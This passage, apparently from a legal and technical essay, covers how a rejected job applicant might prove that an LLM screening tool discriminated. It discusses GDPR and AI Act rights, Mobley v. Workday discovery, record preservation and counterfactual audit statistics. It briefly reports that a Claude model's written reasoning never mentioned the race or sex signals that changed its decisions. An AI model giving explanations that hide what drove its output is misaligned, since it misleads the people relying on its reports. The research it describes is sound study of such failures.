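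Since 2024, section 19A of Britain's Equality Act has also let people without the protected trait sue if the practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. A man whose rating fell because he spent two years caring for a child could probably join Nadia's claim.

### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law offers a separate route. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people, and Article 15 entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Firms have usually avoided both articles by having a person approve the result.

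The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, made that harder. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions, as Workday has been arguing in California.

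The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not get an explanation of it, because SCHUFA would deny having made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

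If Paul's firm rejects nearly everyone rated below 70, the rating looks like OQ's score in *SCHUFA*, even though Paul clicks "reject" himself. The firm could point out that *SCHUFA* concerned separate companies, whereas it both commissions the rating and makes the decision, so no information can be lost between two organisations. That distinction is fair, but the Court had other reasons for reading "decision" broadly.

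Proving how heavily recruiters rely on a rating is harder. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the CJEU accepted the German court's description of the lenders' behaviour without investigating it. Nadia would need evidence of this second link to gain the right to information that might help her prove the first. A data protection authority is better placed to get that evidence, since it can demand the firm's records of ratings and decisions.

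Whether the rating counts as the decision also matters because Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on data revealing ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A CV that mentions a Bangladeshi women's association contains such data. If the rating counts as the decision and mentioning the association affected it, the firm may have broken the GDPR even if Nadia can't prove discrimination.

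### The explanation owed

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Its explanation suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it almost certainly did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

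The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. Telling her how far a change in her data would have altered the result could be enough.

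An explanation of that sort would amount to a counterfactual audit of Nadia's own file, carried out by the firm. The firm can produce one even though it can't translate the LLM's calculations into a list of weights, because anyone with access can change the name and run the file again. But the ruling does not specify which data the firm must vary. The firm might change her years of experience and report that two more years would have brought her to 70, without changing her name. The ruling also does not mention a noise baseline. Nadia should ask for one, and for the effect of the name and the association specifically.

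Companies often answer such requests by claiming trade secrecy. The Court held that a company must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't replace that decision with a general rule excluding trade secrets from disclosure.

### Britain's test of human involvement

Britain has moved away from Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, do not apply retroactively, and replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. People subject to a significant automated decision have the right to receive information about it, put their case, have a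 person intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the expectation as requiring a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change the outcome. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations interpret "meaningful" inconsistently.

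The British test and the *SCHUFA* test could lead to different results for the same recruiter. Suppose Paul opens every CV, spends two minutes on it, and can overrule any rating but almost never does. A European court could find that he draws strongly on the ratings. A British court might find his involvement meaningful, because the British test considers his review and his power to overrule as well as the outcomes. *SCHUFA* was decided after Britain's departure from the EU took full effect, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it.

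If an authority found Paul's involvement meaningless, Nadia would have strong evidence that her rating decided the outcome. A finding that his involvement was meaningful would not clear the firm of discrimination, because section 136 would still apply.

### The AI Act and the liability directives

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds a right that applies even when a human makes the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, if they significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This would give Nadia the firm's own account of the second link. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Tools that do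 only preparatory work are exempt, which a supplier might claim for a tool that writes summaries, but the exemption doesn't apply to tools that profile people.

The right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in 2026 the Parliament and member states agreed to move the date for uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027. The right is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision defining them is among those delayed, so the later date is the safer assumption. British law has no equivalent of the Act.

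The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and its preamble states that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. It therefore does not cover a lost interview, although an applicant who became clinically depressed because of a defective rating might have an argument for compensation.

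The AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have been of limited help to claimants like Nadia, because its preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision in which the AI had only supplied information or advice. The stated ground was that causation is then no harder to prove than without AI. That is open to dispute, since it can be hard to separate Paul's judgement from the number on his screen.

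### Does the shifted burden suffice?

Sargeant and Magnusson are fairly optimistic about the existing law. They argue that liability is easier to establish in Britain than in the US, because a claimant need not prove intent or explain a disparity, and that EU law is broadly the same. On this view, an opaque model mainly disadvantages the employer, because an employer that can't explain its own tool can't disprove discrimination.

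Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, argued in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that victims of algorithmic discrimination can rarely establish even an initial case without access to the data and the model, and proposed using data protection law to get that access. In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) write that courts struggle to assess causation when algorithms are opaque, and stress that fairness in court depends on equal access to evidence.

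The optimists and the sceptics are mostly describing different stages of a claim. The optimists are right about what happens after the burden of proof shifts, while *Efobi* supports the sceptics about what happens before. An employee whose union can compile pay figures may do well under the present rules, but a single outside applicant probably won't unless a regulator or a court makes the firm produce its records.

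Binkyte and colleagues propose a way for courts to assess the tool's own contribution. They ask whether the outcome would have differed without the algorithm, as well as whether it would have differed without the trait. They start from the total effect of a trait A on an outcome y:

P(y | do(A = a₁)) − P(y | do(A = a₀))

The total effect of a trait is the change in the probability of the outcome when the trait changes, along with everything that depends on it. One can calculate it for past human decisions and for the algorithm's predictions, then compare the results. In Nadia's firm, the second calculation should use the decisions recruiters made after seeing the model's ratings, since the model doesn't decide alone. If being a woman lowered the chance of an interview by 6 percentage points before the ratings were introduced and by 12 points afterwards, the ratings would have added 6 points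 to the disadvantage.

The comparison can work against claimants because the model may have learned the recruiters' old bias and now be passing it on. If the effect was 6 points both before and after the tool was introduced, the comparison would show no added effect from the tool, but women would still be losing interviews because of their sex. Neither the directives nor the Equality Act excuses an employer on the ground that its recruiters discriminated just as much without software.

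## Obtaining the records that show what the model said and what the person did

A claimant who wants to compare a firm's decisions before and after it bought a tool, or the ratings that one application gets under two names, needs records that she doesn't have. The firm, its software supplier and the company that runs the model each hold some of them, and each may delete them on its own schedule. Nadia needs enough of these records to rerun her application as the model first received it and to reconstruct the few minutes Paul spent on it.

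### What each link needs

| Link | Record | What it can show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The application, and the text the software extracted from it | What the model had in front of it | Firm or supplier |
| First | The prompt and system instructions | What the model had to assess, and any penalty someone wrote in | Firm and supplier |
| First | Retrieved material | Other documents the software added, such as past employees' CVs | Supplier |
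| First | Model version and settings | Which model to rerun, and how much randomness it used | Supplier or model developer |
| Both | The output | The rating and summary on the day | Firm or supplier |
| Second | The screen layout | Whether Paul met the rating before the CV | Supplier |
| Second | Logs of views and clicks | The order of events and the time he took | Supplier, for the firm |
| Second | Edits, overrides, notes and stated reasons | Whether he ever departed from the tool, and why | Firm |
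| Second | The same records for other applicants | How he treated similar people with different ratings | Firm or supplier |

The CV that Nadia submitted may differ from the version the model received. Recruiting software often converts a CV to plain text first, and the conversion can drop a column or scramble dates. An expert who reruns the model on the original CV would then be testing a different input.

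The model usually receives more than one set of instructions. Paul's firm may have written "rate this candidate from 0 to 100", while the supplier added standing instructions, often called the system prompt, that nobody at the firm has seen. Some tools also search for other documents and add them to the prompt. If these include the CVs of people the firm hired before, mostly men, comparison with them could lower a woman's rating even though both sets of instructions look neutral.

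For the second link, the order of events matters most. If the log shows that the rating loaded at 10:02 and that Paul clicked "reject" at 10:03 without opening the CV, his own judgement of her experience can hardly explain the result. If he had kept the CV open for four minutes, the log would be more ambiguous, because the rating was on the screen the whole time and no log shows what he read.

### What disappears

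Suppose the firm kept the 61 and the summary, but the developer has since retired that version of the model. Nadia knows what Paul saw, but nobody can test whether a different name on her CV would have changed it. A newer model from the same developer may treat her CV quite differently, so a test on it is weak evidence about the old one. If the firm had used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it could have kept a copy, but a commercial model becomes unavailable when its developer switches it off. Some firms don't know which version they used, because they request a model by a general name that the developer redirects to newer versions.

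In the opposite case, the model still runs but nobody stored the output. An expert can measure the noise baseline for Nadia's file, but the summary Paul read may have been one of the few that included the phrase about needing support in a leadership role. Software that writes a new summary whenever someone opens the page creates the same problem, because the version the firm prints for its lawyers may differ from the one Paul read.

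### What a preservation demand should name

In the US, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a letter from the claimant fixes a date by which it could. A request to keep "all documents relating to my application" may save little more than the CV and the rejection email. Nadia's letter should name:

- the text extracted from her CV, and every rating, ranking and summary about her, including any that the software later replaced;
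- the prompts, system instructions, retrieved documents, model version and settings in use that day;
- the logs of what Paul opened and clicked, with his notes, edits and messages about the post;
- the same records for everyone else who applied;
- the automatic deletion that has to stop, at the supplier and the model developer as well as the firm.

If the developer has announced a retirement date for the model, the letter should also propose that the two sides agree to run the model repeatedly before then, using her original file and altered copies. The letter should go out quickly because model developers often delete customers' inputs and outputs after about thirty days. A company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve anything until it receives a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, so the letter should ask the firm to use whatever rights its contracts give it to have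 the records kept.

### Mobley: bias tests that lawyers curated

*Mobley v. Workday* has produced detailed rulings on who must hand over evidence, though the judge has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's internal bias tests, the applicant data of employers that use its software, and Workday's own workforce filings. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles the discovery disputes, ordered Workday to produce only the workforce filings.

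Workday claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, over the test data, the code and the results of its bias testing of Candidate Skills Match. It said that its lawyers had directed the testing to give legal advice, and that only people who needed the material for that purpose could see it. The plaintiffs answered that data scientists had written the code, and that privilege covers communications and not facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981).

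Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler accepted the *Upjohn* rule but found a Georgia case, *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004), closer to the facts. Under *Suboh*, the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it are, because they can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests, which Beeler considered "more than mere direction". According to Favro's *AI Governance*, she still found that the tests had some value as evidence of disparate impact, though they were not the best evidence.

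The privilege doesn't cover raw data. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) notes that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its audits. The plaintiffs' expert can therefore attempt a fresh analysis.

Whether a test is privileged also depends on its purpose. Beeler relied on Workday's statement that it had not given these tests to a regulator or used them in running the business. According to Gafni (2026), in *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick*, a blog post from a competing vendor, Workday did not claim privilege over a 2023 audit of Spotlight, another of its tools, that an outside consultant carried out under New York's Local Law 144. Everyday prompts and outputs should be even harder to withhold. Favro contrasts *Mobley* with a copyright case against OpenAI, where the court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs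 as an ordinary business document.

A company can also lose the privilege by using the results. The plaintiffs pointed to a public "AI Fact Sheet" in which Workday said it tests for bias. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege, and Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be fair. If it makes that argument at trial, it will probably have to disclose the tests.

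Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". A district judge reviewing such an order asks only whether the magistrate made a clear mistake, so Lin did not decide the question afresh, and neither ruling binds other courts. Employers' lawyers still have a strong reason to copy Workday's arrangement. Ogletree Deakins, a firm that represents employers, advises starting every significant audit with counsel.

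The ruling most hurts a claimant who must show that a firm knew about a skew and kept the tool anyway, because a privileged test may be the only proof of what the firm knew. A claimant who needs to prove only the skew can ask for access to the tool and have her own expert audit it, since the federal rules let each side ask to test or sample electronic material that the other controls.

### Mobley: who controls the applicants' data

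Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Under Workday's contract, customers own their data. Workday may disclose it where the law requires, but customers can go to court to block the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand and therefore did not control it.

That leaves subpoenas to the employers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some of them had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that contract terms that protect a vendor may leave them to produce the data themselves. This would help Nadia, who is suing the firm, because terms that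 deny the vendor control of the data are good evidence that the employer has control.

The plaintiffs also gave up their request for applicants' names, after telling employers in the subpoenas that they did not need the names. That could make discrimination harder to prove if the employers' records don't state race or sex, because statisticians often estimate both from names.

Workday did have to produce its EEO-1 reports, which count staff each year by sex, race and type of job, and its filings with the office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so Beeler held that these records were relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. They are weaker evidence of causation, because an EEO-1 report leaves out rejected applicants and ages, and a company's workforce reflects many decisions that no tool influenced.

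### The cost of waiting

The plaintiffs could have sought records from the employers much earlier. Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025) cites a June 2025 Bloomberg Law report that Workday itself had suggested subpoenas. Workday also gave the plaintiffs a customer list. Three months later, when Lin reviewed their progress in the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), they had not sent any subpoenas, and their class-certification motion was due in two days.

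The plaintiffs' lawyers also appeared to have left volumes of documents unread for months. An earlier attempt to get the bias tests and customer data had lapsed because they never filed the further brief that Beeler requested. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could adequately represent the class. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed this and said they were talking to the AARP Foundation and others about joining the case. Workday's document production was also incomplete, and Lin accepted that some extension was probably appropriate. The plaintiffs filed the class motion in September, eight months after the January deadline.

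Evidence can be lost when plaintiffs delay requesting it. The proposed classes cover six years of applications to hundreds of employers, none of which is a defendant. Some of these employers may have lawfully deleted the older ratings before anyone asked for them.

### Duties to keep records

Federal regulations require employers to keep hiring records for one year, and to keep everything relevant to a discrimination charge until the case ends. It is debatable whether a rating that appeared briefly on a screen counts as a hiring record. California's employment regulations remove most of that doubt by requiring employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, including the data a system used or produced and any data used to customise it for the employer. This should cover Nadia's rating and summary, but it is less clear whether it covers a log of when Paul looked at them.

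The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to log events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations using their tools must then keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The logs are mainly meant for monitoring the system, so a tool could comply without recording what a recruiter clicked. European data protection law also discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, which gives firms a legitimate reason to delete rejected applicants' files. Stephenson Harwood's *AI at Work* advises British employers to record the degree of human involvement in their decisions, and such records would help Nadia if her firm had kept them.

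### Asking for the data without suing

In Britain and the EU, Nadia can demand a copy of her personal data from the firm, usually free and within a month. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, which suggests the firm would find it hard to withhold an LLM's summary of her CV or Paul's notes about her. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court held that a bank customer was entitled to know when and why staff had looked at his records, but not normally to know their names. *Pankki S*, like *SCHUFA*, does not bind British courts.

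Nadia could therefore learn when someone opened her file, which is part of the second link, but she couldn't get other applicants' ratings this way. She should write to the firm, because only the "controller" that decides how to use the data has to answer. Workday has argued in comments to European regulators that a cloud supplier can choose the technical means of processing without becoming a controller. California gives applicants to larger businesses a similar right of access, which covers inferences about their abilities.

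Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in California in January 2026 over its software, which rates applicants from zero to five on how well they match a job. They argue that these ratings are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, like the background checks that employers buy. If they are right, applicants would have another way to get their scores, because the Act requires an employer to get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and to send her a copy before rejecting her based on it. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates share or customers provide.

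The applicants don't have to prove discrimination to win. But the duty to send a copy is useful to someone who wants to prove it, because the duty applies when the employer bases a rejection "in whole or in part" on the report. An employer that sent Nadia a copy would come close to admitting the second link, and she would have her rating before the rejection was final.

The theory has weak points. The Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others, and a vendor can argue that it only provides software for sorting an employer's own applications. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau endorsed a broad reading of the Act in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in 2025. The Act also gives people a right to see their own files, but that right excludes "risk scores or predictors", so an applicant might be able to get her rating only from the employer.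 If an employer runs an open model on its own computers, no outside company supplies a report.

### When the records are missing

In US federal court, the consequences of missing electronic records depend largely on why they are missing. Suppose the firm deletes Paul's logs after receiving Nadia's letter. If it did so to keep them from her, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the firm, or decide the case against it. If the firm was only careless, the judge can only repair the harm, for example by letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The firm usually faces no penalty if it deleted the logs before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, or never created them.

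In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a man turned down for a teaching job sued a school district that had destroyed hiring records. The Second Circuit held that destroying records that a regulation required the employer to keep can support an inference in favour of someone the regulation protects. Since 2015, drawing such an inference from lost electronic records has required proof of intent, so *Byrnie* is now probably more useful for a recruiter's handwritten notes than for software logs.

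In disparate-impact cases, the Uniform Guidelines let federal agencies infer a disparity when an employer did not keep figures on its selection rates. CDF Labor Law warns that plaintiffs may draw the same inference. That argument will be weaker once the EEOC rescinds its part of the guidelines.

Any inference from a missing record should extend only to what that record would have shown. If Paul's logs are gone, a jury might presume that he followed the rating, but it would still need evidence that Nadia's name had lowered the rating. If the firm instead lost the prompt and the model version, the jury might presume that her name had lowered the rating, but Paul could still testify that he had ignored it.

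British tribunals have more freedom to draw inferences but, as *Efobi* shows, they don't have to. Missing records hurt a British employer most after the burden of proof has shifted, because the employer must then show that ethnicity played no part in a rating it can no longer reproduce.

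## Testing whether a protected trait changes the model's score or recommendation

Suppose the firm has handed over the prompts, Nadia's CV as the software extracted it, and access to the same version of the model. An expert can then test the first link with a counterfactual audit. Researchers have long used the same method on employers, sending them matched applications under different names and counting the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

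An expert can test a model cheaply by running the same CV through it a thousand times, which isn't possible with a recruiter, who can read an application for the first time only once. But a mistake at any step of the test can create a difference in the model's scores or recommendations, or hide one.

### Choosing the files

To find out what happened to Nadia, the expert starts with her own CV. For a disparate-impact claim or a general check of the tool, the expert needs many applications, preferably those the firm received for the job. Researchers without access to those use public or invented CVs.

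Test files can be so strong or so weak that every version gets the same answer, whatever name is on it. An acceptance rate close to 0% or 100% is a sign of this problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran into it in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* when they told Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to be highly selective. The model rejected nearly everyone, so they used an older Claude model for that test.

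It also helps to know whether the tool responds to qualifications at all. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with résumés written for 186 real job advertisements, removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones so that one candidate in a pair was known to be better. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and many models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one instead of declining to choose.

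An expert can help a court understand how much a name affects the model's rating by comparing that effect with the effect of a change in qualifications. For example, the expert might show that changing Nadia's name moves her rating as much as deleting three years of payroll experience.

### Choosing what to change

A name is the obvious way to signal ethnicity, but names also suggest education, income and citizenship, so a gap in results between two names may have little to do with the protected trait. The remedy is to use many names for each group. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested Japanese résumés with twelve pairs of male and female first names, matched for how common they were, and gave every candidate the surname Sato.

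Removing the name from a file is a poor substitute for replacing it with a comparison name. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time. An expert who dropped those refusals without disclosing it would be comparing two different sets of files.

Other signals often accompany a name, and changing them all at once makes it hard to identify which one caused a difference in the model's output. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in name and title, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary, each in two roles, an ordinary recruiter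 and a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

That result alone doesn't show whether the models penalized women or female-coded words such as "empathetic". On 300 of the résumés, the researchers paired some male names with the female-coded words and some female names with the male-coded words. In the ordinary recruiter's role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models tested. In the senior expert's role, they raised it in only one. The male-coded words raised it in every case. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was statistically detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

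A penalty on a woman's name points legally to disparate treatment, but a penalty on words like "empathetic" disadvantages women only if they use those words more often than men, which is a disparate impact argument.

A model may also miss the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in a sample of the versions. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time. If a model can't tell that an applicant is Native American, finding no gap shows little about how it would treat an applicant it did recognise as Native American.

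When a test replaces an affiliation, the new one must be as strong a qualification as the original. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni network to résumés without names, using either Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. They accept that the colleges also differ in prestige. If Nadia's expert deleted the Bangladeshi women's association from her CV, that would remove several years' experience as treasurer as well as the clue to her ethnicity. A better test would give her the same post at another charity of similar size.

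To test for age bias, auditors usually change the graduation year on a CV. They also have to move the job dates, or the CV will show someone who graduated in 1990 and first worked in 2017. A sign of this mistake is that the model's summary starts to mention an employment gap.

### Keeping the employer's set-up

Small changes to the text around a résumé can create or remove a gap between groups of candidates. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The open-source models they tested showed gaps of less than two percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, one model's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points, and three leading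 commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

The largest difference in interview rates was 12 points when Karvonen and Marks averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, but it reached 15 for particular combinations of model, set-up and instruction. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap persisted when they took it out.

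The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the model's recommendation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models recommended jobs less strongly to women when the advertisement used words like "competitive", and that words like "collaborative" partly reversed the penalty. Their candidate profiles stated each person's sex outright, which real CVs often don't, and the job titles changed along with the wording. Their result is therefore a reason to test with the real advertisement, but it doesn't predict what the test will find.

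The result of a test can depend on whether the model chooses between candidates or scores each one separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, with a man's name on one CV and a woman's on the other, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they rated each CV alone, the difference between men and women was negligible. An audit of scores could therefore miss bias in a tool that employers use to rank candidates.

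When a model compares two CVs, their order can affect its choice more than their content. Most of the models Rozado tested leaned towards the candidate listed first. Roy and colleagues found the opposite in four newer models, which picked the stronger CV much more often when it came second. The expert therefore has to run every pair in both orders, and a result that reverses with the order suggests that position influenced the choice.

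The same score can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues asked each of their models for a score out of 100 and, separately, for a decision to shortlist or reject, then calculated the cutoff score that best separated the shortlisted candidates from the rejected ones. The cutoffs were 53, 56, 73 and 73. Nadia's 61 would therefore fall on the shortlisting side for two of these models and the rejecting side for the other two.

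An audit of the model alone, using a researcher's own prompt and format, is therefore weak evidence about Paul's software. It may help Nadia make her allegations plausible at the start of a lawsuit, as research on similar tools helped Mobley, but it can't establish what the firm's tool did to her. Published tests of the underlying model are also weak evidence when a vendor cites them to defend its product.

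Asking the model to explain its decision is no substitute for the test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which a version of Claude changed its decision when only the race or sex signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

### Repeating each version

Each version needs enough runs to establish the noise baseline, even with the randomness set to zero. Roy and colleagues made twenty calls per résumé at that setting. Hoffstedde and colleagues ran each condition once. Their average over many résumés is still informative, but they can't say whether a gap on any single résumé would appear again in a second run.

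Without a baseline for how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, ordinary variation can look like discrimination. Keita and colleagues also asked their models to suggest jobs for each candidate, and the lists for the male and female versions of the same résumé had few titles in common. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini on eight other résumés, the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.527 between male and female versions and 0.517 between two answers to an identical prompt. This suggests that the differences in this check came from the model's inconsistency, not the candidate's gender.

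Suppose the model rates Nadia's file fifty times under her own name, averaging 62, and fifty times under the name Claire Hughes, averaging 73.5. Each set has a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 2 points. The margin of error on the difference is then about 0.8 points either way, so random variation between runs can't plausibly explain the 11.5-point gap. If every run as Hughes reaches 70 and no run under Nadia's own name does, a rating under the name Hughes would have put her among the people Paul usually interviews.

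But fifty runs of two names still test only two names, so the expert should repeat the test with, say, ten Bangladeshi names and ten English ones. If the names' averages overlap almost completely between the two groups, the penalty attaches to "Nadia Rahman" rather than to Bangladeshi names in general, and is much harder to call ethnic. If all ten English names come out ahead of all ten Bangladeshi ones, the expert can calculate how likely that is by chance. If ethnicity were irrelevant, a random shuffle would produce that split about once in 185,000 tries.

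### Comparing within pairs

When the audit covers many CVs, the expert should compare each file with its own altered copy. For file *i*, the difference is

dᵢ = (average score of version A) − (average score of version B)

and the estimated effect is the average of these differences over all *n* files. Its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

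Pairing matters because scores are likely to vary far more between different CVs than between two versions of the same CV with different names. Suppose a trait lowers scores by 2 points on average, and the scores of different CVs have a standard deviation of 15. If the expert compares 100 CVs from one group with 100 different CVs from the other, the standard error is about 2.1 points, which is too large to detect the effect reliably. If the expert instead compares each of 100 CVs with a copy in which only the trait is changed, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 0.5 points, a quarter of the effect.

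The sample size *n* is the number of CVs, not the number of runs. An expert who runs fifty CVs twenty times each and reports a thousand observations overstates the strength of the evidence. The other side can catch this by comparing the reported sample size with the number of CVs.

### Significance and size

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 5% of the time. An expert who tests enough names, jobs and groups will therefore find significant gaps even in a fair tool. Keita and colleagues made 555 salary comparisons for each role, about 28 of which would look significant by chance even if the model were fair, so they applied a standard correction that tightens the threshold as the number of tests grows. Lawyers should ask how many comparisons the other side's expert ran, including any left out of the report.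 Ideally, both experts would decide which comparisons to run before they start testing.

Statistical significance also doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés out of 100. The résumés had names that signalled race and sex, and their qualifications were randomly assigned. They summarise the work in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, women scored about 0.45 points higher than men with the same qualifications, and Black men scored about 0.30 points lower than white men. These small gaps were easy to detect because there were so many résumés.

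Small score gaps matter at a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants, a Black woman's chance of getting through would rise by 1.7 percentage points and a Black man's would fall by 1.4, so the bias would exclude about one Black male applicant in seventy. That could support a group claim against a large employer, but an individual would struggle to show that the bias had excluded him. The expert should therefore report the score gap, its margin of error, and the share of applicants it would move above or below the score at which recruiters change their behaviour.

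Standardised measures can mislead when a model's ratings barely vary. Cohen's d, a common one, divides the gap by the standard deviation of the scores, and textbooks treat 0.8 as large. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports values above 2, partly because some models gave almost the same rating every time. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of only one point, a two-point gap gives a d of 2, though a recruiter might not notice it.

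An average near zero can also hide large effects on particular people. Roy and colleagues found no significant average effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes, which in their data include Nadar and Yadav. Yet on one weakened résumé, a model scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78, although both had scored 85 on the full version. On another, a different model scored "Sneha Yadav" at 78 and "Sneha Jha" at 55. The researchers picked out these cases after seeing the scores, and some may be flukes. But because *Bostock* concerns individuals, a claimant doesn't need a group average if their own file shows such a gap consistently over repeated runs.

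### Why the audits disagree

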